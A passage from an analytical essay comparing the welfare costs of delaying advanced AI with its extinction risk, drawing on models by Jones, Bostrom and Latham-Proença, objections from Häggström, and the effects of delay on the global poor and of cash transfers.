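| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

At η = 2 or 3, longer life accounts for almost the entire cutoff. A planner who would reject a 5 percent risk of extinction in exchange for higher income would accept a 25 percent risk in exchange for longer lives. The middle column hardly varies with η, so the dispute over curvature matters much less to someone who expects AI to extend life a great deal. In Jones's results, even infinite consumption raises the last column only to 30 percent at η = 2 and 27 percent at η = 3.

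The cutoffs rise this much because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". His total discount rate is ρ plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Halving mortality lowers this rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of utility worth a third more. A planner would accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything for that gain, whatever the shape of u(c).

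Caring more about the future strengthens the effect of lower mortality on the cutoff. Jones assumed that AI brings infinite consumption and lowered ρ minus the birth rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. The cutoff at η = 2 then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend life, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality. Halving mortality cuts the total discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable.

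Much of that extra value comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, it would be almost 150 times as large as it would otherwise be. Jones argues that his result doesn't depend on this faster growth. In his example, a fixed number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespans doubles total welfare. Without discounting, a planner would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double lifespans.

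The population still doubles in that example, but then stops growing. Suppose instead that people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that population growth stayed the same. The total discount rate would remain at 2 percent, and the cutoff at η = 2 would return to 4.9 percent. A planner who adds up everyone's utility is indifferent between one person living for 200 years and two people living for 100 years each at the same standard of living.

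Most people who want to live longer would find that a strange way to value their lives. The number of births makes no difference to someone who cares only about their own future. With a ρ of 1 percent and Jones's death rates, that person would make the same calculation as Jones's planner and accept the same 29 percent risk at η = 2. The case for hurrying to extend life is therefore most secure if it rests on the interests of people who already exist.

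### Bostrom's model for existing people

Bostrom considers that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only people now alive and asks when they should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies.

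When the only alternative is never launching, a risk x increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good. The first result says little about when to launch, because it treats 40 years of ordinary life as the best that anyone could otherwise hope for.

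In the basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile, people face a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in risk > 2.5% × (1 − present risk) − 0.07%

If the present risk is 5 percent, it has to fall by 2.3 percentage points a year to justify waiting. In the earlier example of a hundredfold rise in income, at η = 2, a fall of 0.18 points was enough. The prospect of a cure for ageing makes the required improvement in safety about 13 times as large.

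Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. He adds a pure time preference of 3 percent, then makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and finally makes each additional year of life worth less than the one before. The table gives his optimal delays after each step, with the earlier assumptions kept in place.

| Starting risk and yearly reduction in it | Basic model | Time preference added | Better life added | Diminishing value of years added |
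|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, reduced by half | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | none | 4.4 months |
| 20%, reduced by a tenth | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50%, reduced by a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, reduced by a hundredth | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 80%, reduced by a tenth | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Time preference lengthens the delay because it reduces the present value of the added years of life. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 years in present terms, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The longer life is then 1.8 times as valuable as the shorter one instead of 35 times. People who care little about distant years therefore behave much as if they were satiated with life, even though no year has become less enjoyable.

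The better life would be after a successful launch, the shorter the best delay, but only up to a point. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching immediately is never best when the initial risk of failure is above 34 percent, however good life would become afterwards. When life after launch would be much better than life now, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it. They should then wait as long as the risk of a failed launch is falling faster than their risk of dying before launch is growing.

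Even with the delays in the last column, the risk remains high. In the third row, people launch after 8.4 years at a risk of 20.6 percent. Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research advances fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving development to less scrupulous countries.

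The best launch date also depends on age and health. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live would wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left would wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old or ill have less to lose and can't wait for the risk to fall.

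### Diminishing value of income and diminishing value of years

The utility curve u(c) applies to consumption within a year. A second curve describes how much better a whole life becomes as it gets longer. We can infer little about one curve from evidence about the other, because a person may have all the possessions they want and still want to go on living.

In Bostrom's model, income can matter only through the quality of life after the launch. He assumes that life becomes twice as good, which is a larger improvement than a hundredfold rise in consumption would bring. Such a rise makes a year 1.8 times as good under log utility, 1.17 times at η = 2 and 1.08 times at η = 3. The rest of the improvement would have to come from better health, new goods or something else not included in u(c).

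These smaller improvements change the optimal delay. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year and a time preference of 3 percent, the optimal delay is 7.2 years under log utility, 9.8 years at η = 2 and 10.5 years at η = 3. It would be 11.3 years if higher income added nothing to welfare. Faster-diminishing marginal utility of consumption therefore still favours waiting longer, but the value of longer life limits how long a wait it can justify.

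Bostrom's second curve raises a person's total years, adjusted for quality and time preference, to the power of 0.74. This gives an elasticity of marginal utility of 0.26, far below the working range of 1.2 to 2 for consumption. Without time preference, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between dying now and living twice as long, and would need at least a 60 percent chance of the longer life to accept the gamble.

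He takes his elasticity of 0.26 from research in health economics, which typically finds powers between 0.65 and 0.85. Those estimates concern lifespans people can expect to have, so applying them to 1,400 years is as speculative as applying estimates of η to incomes of $4 million. The elasticity must be below 1 in his formula. At 1 or above, having no years left would be infinitely bad, so nobody would accept the slightest risk of immediate death for any reward.

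A stronger version of diminishing value is the view that about seventy years fill a human life like a cup, so that dying earlier is bad but further years add little. Bostrom acknowledges that this would make the best delay significantly longer, because the young could lose decades that matter for the sake of mostly unimportant extra years. He rejects the view as a confusion of old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

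The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health. It doesn't show how much anyone would value a nine-hundredth year. Boredom, or the loss of any connection with one's earlier self, could make very long lives worth less than their length suggests. A time preference of 3 percent a year makes this question less important, since it already gives such distant years almost no weight.

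### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work had helped to establish. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question outright. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

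Commenters on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper raised similar objections. One said that people want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may wish to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer delay but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue needed a separate analysis, which he had left for future work. He compared his calculation to advice about the risks of an operation, which leaves the final decision to the patient.

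Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had cared only about people then alive, they would have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality, and we might not be here. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete morality. He sees it as one element of a more plausible view, and thinks philosophers can learn something by working out the implications of each element separately.

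This is a fair defence of the research, but it makes the results a poor guide to policy on their own. One commenter tested how much the results change if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all later generations. In the basic model, with a 50 percent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait about 20 years before launching instead of nine. This modest concern for the future would cut the acceptable risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19 percent to 6.

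Häggström also suspects Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while leaving himself room to disown it. Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which readers are more likely to remember than the disclaimer.

### A late income compared with a late cure

The same units can show when a delay in medicine matters more than a delay in income. Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so the average person has a 0.76 percent chance of dying during a year's delay. For simplicity, suppose everyone has the income of an average American today and would have a hundred times that income afterwards. Each year of life gained is then worth 10.6 years of present consumption under log utility, 6.99 at η = 2 and 6.5 at η = 3.

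Consider a set of cures that would save a third of the people who die each year and give each of them 15 more years. Delaying the cures by a year costs the average person

0.76% × 1/3 × 15 ≈ 0.038 years of life

or about two weeks. At η = 2 that is worth 0.26 years of present consumption, roughly a quarter of the loss from delaying the income. The table compares this with larger medical gains.

| Loss from a year's delay, in years of present consumption per person | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
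|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold rise in income | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Cures that give a third of the dying 15 more years | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Better health that makes every year a tenth better | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, with time preference of 3 percent | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, without time preference | 112 | 74 | 69 |

At η = 2, the delay in medicine does more harm than the delay in income if AI would give those who die during the year at least 19 more years of life on average. The requirement is 57 years under log utility and 10 years at η = 3. These figures assume that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If it is worth eleven, the requirement at η = 2 falls to about 11 years. Curing a single disease is unlikely to add that much on average, since most people who die are old and another illness would often kill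 them soon afterwards. Slowing or reversing ageing could easily add more.

The comparison also assumes that the delay postpones the cure by as long as it postpones the income. Long clinical trials don't change this by themselves, because a treatment discovered a year late and tested for ten years still reaches patients a year late. But if researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, faster discovery may save few lives until they can run more trials. If a pause delayed income by a year but medicine by only three months, each person who died during those months would have to lose about 75 years of life for the medical loss to exceed the income loss at η = 2.

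Finally, delaying AI postpones a cure only if the cure depends on the AI being delayed. Specialised medical AI might achieve much of the same progress while developers hold back more dangerous general systems. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing from another source could make a much longer wait worthwhile. In one of his scenarios with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years if the death rate stays at today's level. If the death rate had already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would last 6.3 years, or about 15 years with a time preference of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

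## What delay costs the global poor

Most of the losses calculated so far are for someone with an average American income. At a high η, someone living on a few dollars a day loses far more, because they are on the steep part of the same utility curve.

### The same gain on a fiftieth of the income

Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by X. If the average American consumes 1 and another person consumes c, a year's delay lowers that person's utility by

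u(Xc) − u(c) = c^(1−η) × (u(X) − u(1))

The last bracket is the American's own loss, so someone with a fiftieth of the American's consumption loses 50^(η−1) times as much utility. Jones puts the American's consumption at $40,000 a year, which means this person lives on $800 a year, or $2.19 a day.

| Loss from delaying a hundredfold gain by a year, in years of the average American's consumption | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
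|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 99 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Person on $800 a year | 2 | 4.6 | 13 | 50 | 1,250 |

At any given η, both people lose the same number of years of their own consumption. At η = 2 each loses 0.99 years, which is $39,600 for the American and $792 for the poor person. But a dollar does 2,500 times as much good for the poor person, so the poor person's welfare loss is 50 times as large. Negishi weights would remove this difference from the calculation.

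Delay matters for the poor person even if AI would bring them much less than a hundredfold gain. At η = 2, an extra 2 percent, or $16 a year, adds as much utility for someone on $800 as a hundredfold rise in income does for the American. If AI instead lowered the poor person's income by 2 percent, perhaps by taking over work they sell, the harm would cancel out the American's entire gain. Under log utility (η = 1), a 2 percent change for the poor person is worth less than half a percent of the American's gain.

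### Who bears the loss

Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* shows that the poorest half of the world now spends more in total than the richest 1 percent, so the top 1 percent spend, on average, just under 50 times as much per person. The global median income in 2026 is $290 a month, or about $3,480 a year, according to Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality*. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 10.4 percent of people lived in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day, in 2024. The World Bank's *WBG Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025) reports that 3.7 billion people, about 45 percent of the world, lived on less than $8.30 a day in 2025.

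These figures closely fit a bell curve for the logarithm of income, with a standard deviation of 0.91 and a median income of $9.50 a day. The curve puts 10 percent of people below $3 a day and 44 percent below $8.30. The table uses it to estimate who would bear the loss if AI that multiplied everyone's consumption by a hundred arrived a year late.

| η | Share borne by the poorest tenth | By the poorest half | By the richest tenth | Average loss per person, in years of the average American's consumption |
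|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 36% | 13 |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 68% | 4% | 6.8 |
| 2 | 36% | 82% | 1% | 17 |
| 3 | 70% | 97% | 0.1% | 350 |

The curve contains too few very rich people, so the first row understates their share of lost output. The last row depends almost entirely on the incomes of the very poorest, which surveys measure badly. The final column compares household survey data with Jones's American figure, which uses somewhat different prices.

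Even so, a central result for rich countries, that a higher η reduces the loss from delay, is reversed in the final column. As η rises from 1 to 2, the loss to an average American falls from 4.6 years of consumption to one, but the average loss worldwide rises from 4.6 to 17. Diminishing marginal utility is therefore not a reason to think that delay does little harm to the world as a whole, unless most of AI's gains would not have reached the poor anyway.

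### A formula that rates poor lives as worse than death

Jones chose the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption to an average American. At η = 2, this makes utility 7 − 1/c, which is zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Utility is negative below that level, which implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead.

| η | Income at which the formula rates life as no better than death | Share of the world below it, from the fitted curve |
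|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | almost nobody |
| 1.2 | $776 | 5% |
| 1.5 | $2,500 | 36% |
| 2 | $5,700 | 71% |
| 3 | $11,100 | 90% |

The last two shares are probably somewhat too high, again because the curve has too few rich people. But the median person earns about $3,480, so at η = 2 the formula certainly assigns negative utility to the lives of more than half of humanity. It gives a year of life on $800 a utility of −43, seven times the size of the positive utility it gives a year of American life.

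Jones's calculation of acceptable extinction risk breaks down when applied worldwide. At η = 2 and without ordinary growth, average utility across the world would be about −10, so a planner would see extinction as an improvement and would accept any risk short of certain death for a hundredfold gain. For Americans alone, the highest acceptable risk was 14 percent. A high η made the planner cautious only because Jones calibrated the model to a rich country.

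Very poor people don't behave as if they would be better off dead. If the value of life rises with income as slowly as Viscusi and Masterman's synthesis suggests, someone living on $800 a year would value a year of life at nearly 29 times their annual consumption. This is a long extrapolation, but the result is the opposite of what the formula implies.

Raising ū for everyone would remove the negative utilities. For life on $800 to be just worth living at η = 2, ū would have to be 50. A year of an American's life would then be worth 49 years of consumption, or almost $2 million, which is above the top of the official US range. The highest acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption would fall from 7.1 percent to 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner avoided negative utilities in a similar way.

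A lower η gives a more plausible value. With log utility (η = 1), someone on $800 would value a year of life at 2.1 years of their own consumption, which is low but not absurd. At an η of 1.2, the bottom of the range that the evidence supports, the value is already close to zero.

Another repair is to let η vary with income. Suppose η is 1 below $40,000 and 2 above it. Everyone above $99 a year then has a life worth living, and the American results don't change. Delaying a hundredfold gain by a year lowers the utility of someone on $800 by 4.4, which is about four and a half times the American's loss instead of 50 times. No evidence points to a change at exactly $40,000, but the example shows that a planner can believe marginal utility falls steeply among the rich without concluding that poor people's lives aren't worth living.

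In this version, the interests of rich and poor also conflict. If the alternative is never having AI, an average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 14 percent for a permanent hundredfold gain, while someone living on $800 should accept up to 68 percent. People in extreme poverty have less to lose and more to gain, provided that the gains reach them.

### A model in which AI reaches poor countries late

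*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models how long the gains might take to arrive. The technical note accompanies an essay for Coefficient Giving, where Latham-Proença makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries.

The model treats production as many tasks, from driving lorries to filing taxes. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, so they automate harder tasks as machines get cheaper. In the central scenario, leading economies go from their present level of automation to full automation in 15 years, and growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year.

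Poorer countries follow the same path later, partly because their labour costs less. In an example from Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe who costs $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity or engineers. The lag in years is

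lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years, and machines are ten times less competitive with labour in a poor country than in a rich one, the lag is 3 × log₂(10), or about ten years.

A fixed lag in years becomes a widening gap in income as growth speeds up. Once AI adds 16 percentage points to yearly growth in both groups of countries, each year of lag is worth a further 16 percent or so of income. The income a poor country would have had without a ten-year lag, divided by what it actually has, is

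e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 4.95

The gap reaches this size in year 25 and then stays there. It is the gap between two possible futures for the same countries, not between poor countries and rich ones. Average income in developing countries outside China starts at $4,200. The model implies that by year 25 it would be about $108,000 without the lag and $22,000 with it, so even with the lag these countries would be about five times as rich as they are now.

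### How the model values the loss

Latham-Proença uses log utility and values a 1 percent rise in one person's income for a year at 500 "Coefficient Giving dollars" and saving a life at 3.3 million. On this scale, the lag lowers the welfare of 5.4 billion people over 25 years by as much as the loss of 1.86 billion lives. Shortening the lag by one year is worth as much as saving about 115 million lives.

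These conversions value a life equally at every income and otherwise use only differences in income, so the problem of negative utility never arises. They count a year of life as equal to two units of log income, which is what Jones's log curve implies for someone living on about $730 a year. For someone on $4,200, the curve implies nearly four units, and using that value would reduce the figure of 1.86 billion lives to about a billion.

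The choice of η matters more. Leaving aside population growth, the lag deprives the average person of the equivalent of 18 years of present consumption over the 25 years under log utility, but only about 5.5 years at η = 2. The loss is smaller at η = 2 because much of the consumption gap opens after people in these countries have become considerably richer, and η = 2 gives less weight to gains at higher incomes than log utility does. If the gap persists after the 25 years, the loss grows by another 1.6 years of present consumption every year indefinitely under log utility, but by less than one year in total at η = 2.

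The model also measures income instead of consumption. Its 18 percent growth rate comes from a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which 56 percent of output goes into new machines. A country growing that fast would consume a much smaller share of its income than countries do today. The scenario also assumes an η of 2, which does not match the η of 1 in the welfare calculation. Setting η to 1 in the same growth formula would give 36 percent growth, but would require investing 92 percent of output.

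Latham-Proença studies the lag between countries, but the model can also describe a pause in leading countries. If AI starts a year late everywhere and the lag stays at ten years, poor countries receive it in year 11 instead of year 10. By year 25, the average person there has lost the equivalent of 0.9 years of present consumption under log utility, or 0.4 at η = 2. Under the model's own conversion, the total loss with log utility is equivalent to roughly 100 million lives. The 0.9-year loss per person is much smaller than the 4.6 years lost by delaying an overnight hundredfold leap by a year, because the gains come gradually and many of them arrive after year 25.

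### Whether a ten-year lag is realistic

The ten-year figure relies mainly on history. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They fitted a curve of the same basic shape to each technology's spread. A later curve meant that the technology had arrived late in that country, while a lower one meant that people used it less even after it arrived.

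On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The average lag was 130 years for spinning machinery but six for the internet, and lags shrank faster in poorer countries than in Western ones. But after accounting for income, non-Western countries use a technology on average only 47 percent as intensively as Western countries do, and the gap is larger for newer inventions. Western incomes rose from 1.9 times those of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and in Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in the spread of technology explain about three quarters of that increase.

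Latham-Proença estimates that slow countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. The rest of the ten years allows for less intensive use. But a permanent shortfall in use isn't really a delay, because a country that automates only half as much never catches up.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, similarly objected that poorer countries often never completed earlier industrial revolutions, and that the few that did began by exporting goods made with cheap labour. If AI takes over that work, poorer countries may lose this way to industrialise. In the Coefficient Giving essay, Latham-Proença concedes that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country eventually reaches full automation. An article on VoxDev, a site about development economics, describes the same danger for basic online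 services such as copyediting and logo design.

Recent evidence on AI is mixed. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) warns that poorer countries may benefit less because they have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services in which AI helps most. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, think catching up depends less on access to AI than on a country's capacity. But *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* finds that middle-income countries, though not low-income ones, use AI more than their wealth would predict. The lag may therefore be shortest for people already some way out of poverty.

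Other objections concern the boom itself. The Coefficient Giving essay acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. It also cites an IMF scenario in which high AI adoption raises sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent in total over ten years. If firms automate only half of the tasks people now do, growth peaks at 7.7 percent, and the welfare loss from the lag falls by almost two thirds. If robots can't do most physical work, poor countries could specialise in it, and Latham-Proença accepts that the argument would then matter much less.

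Delay would hurt the poor even if the boom were small. At η = 2, if the IMF's 4 percent gain reached someone living on $800 a year, it would add about twice as much utility per year as a hundredfold rise would for an average American. The welfare loss from delay therefore depends far more on how widely the gains would spread than on how rich Americans would become.

### Transfers as an alternative to speed

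Giving poor people money might help them more cheaply than speeding up AI. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries that together have half of the world's poor. It estimates that reducing the poverty rate in those countries from 12 to 1 percent would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times what it would cost if officials knew exactly how far each household fell below the poverty line, but a fifth of the cost of a universal basic income. Worldwide, such a programme would cost about 0.3 percent of global GDP, or roughly $318 billion a year according to Stanford GSB.

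Raising someone from $800 a year to the $3-a-day line takes $295. At η = 2, this adds nearly 14 times as much utility as an average American gains from receiving a hundredfold gain a year earlier. Four years of such payments would make up for a one-year delay in the $800 earner's own hundredfold gain. Under log utility, it would take 15 years. Running the whole programme for 15 years would cost between 1 and 4.5 percent of one year's world output.

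These payments would compensate only people in extreme poverty. At η = 2, the poorest tenth bears about a third of the world's loss from delay, and most of the rest falls on people who live on more than $3 a day and would receive nothing. Transfers also can't replace medicines that don't exist yet.

A more basic objection is that nobody has committed to paying the compensation. The world could have afforded 0.3 percent of its output for years, yet the World Bank reports that progress against extreme poverty has stalled. It expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than now unless growth per person picks up. A planner shouldn't treat the harm from a pause as compensated just because compensation would be inexpensive.

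The same unwillingness weakens the case for speed. If rich countries won't give up 0.3 percent of output now, they may not share the proceeds of AI either, and poor people would then benefit only through cheaper goods, new medicines and better technology at work. Sharing would be easier after a boom. In a world a hundred times richer, $318 billion would be only 0.003 percent of output, and at a high η giving it up would barely reduce the donors' welfare. But people in rich countries have become many times richer since 1870 without closing the gap, so greater wealth alone may not be enough.

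A pause could also be combined with faster adoption. In Latham-Proença's model, AI that starts a year late but spreads a year faster reaches poor countries on the same date as it would have without the delay, so they lose no income. Cheaper credit, reliable electricity and technical training might shorten the lag, and governments could begin work on them during a pause. Nobody has shown how much it would take to shorten the lag by a year, and the Coefficient Giving essay leaves its policy proposals to a later post.
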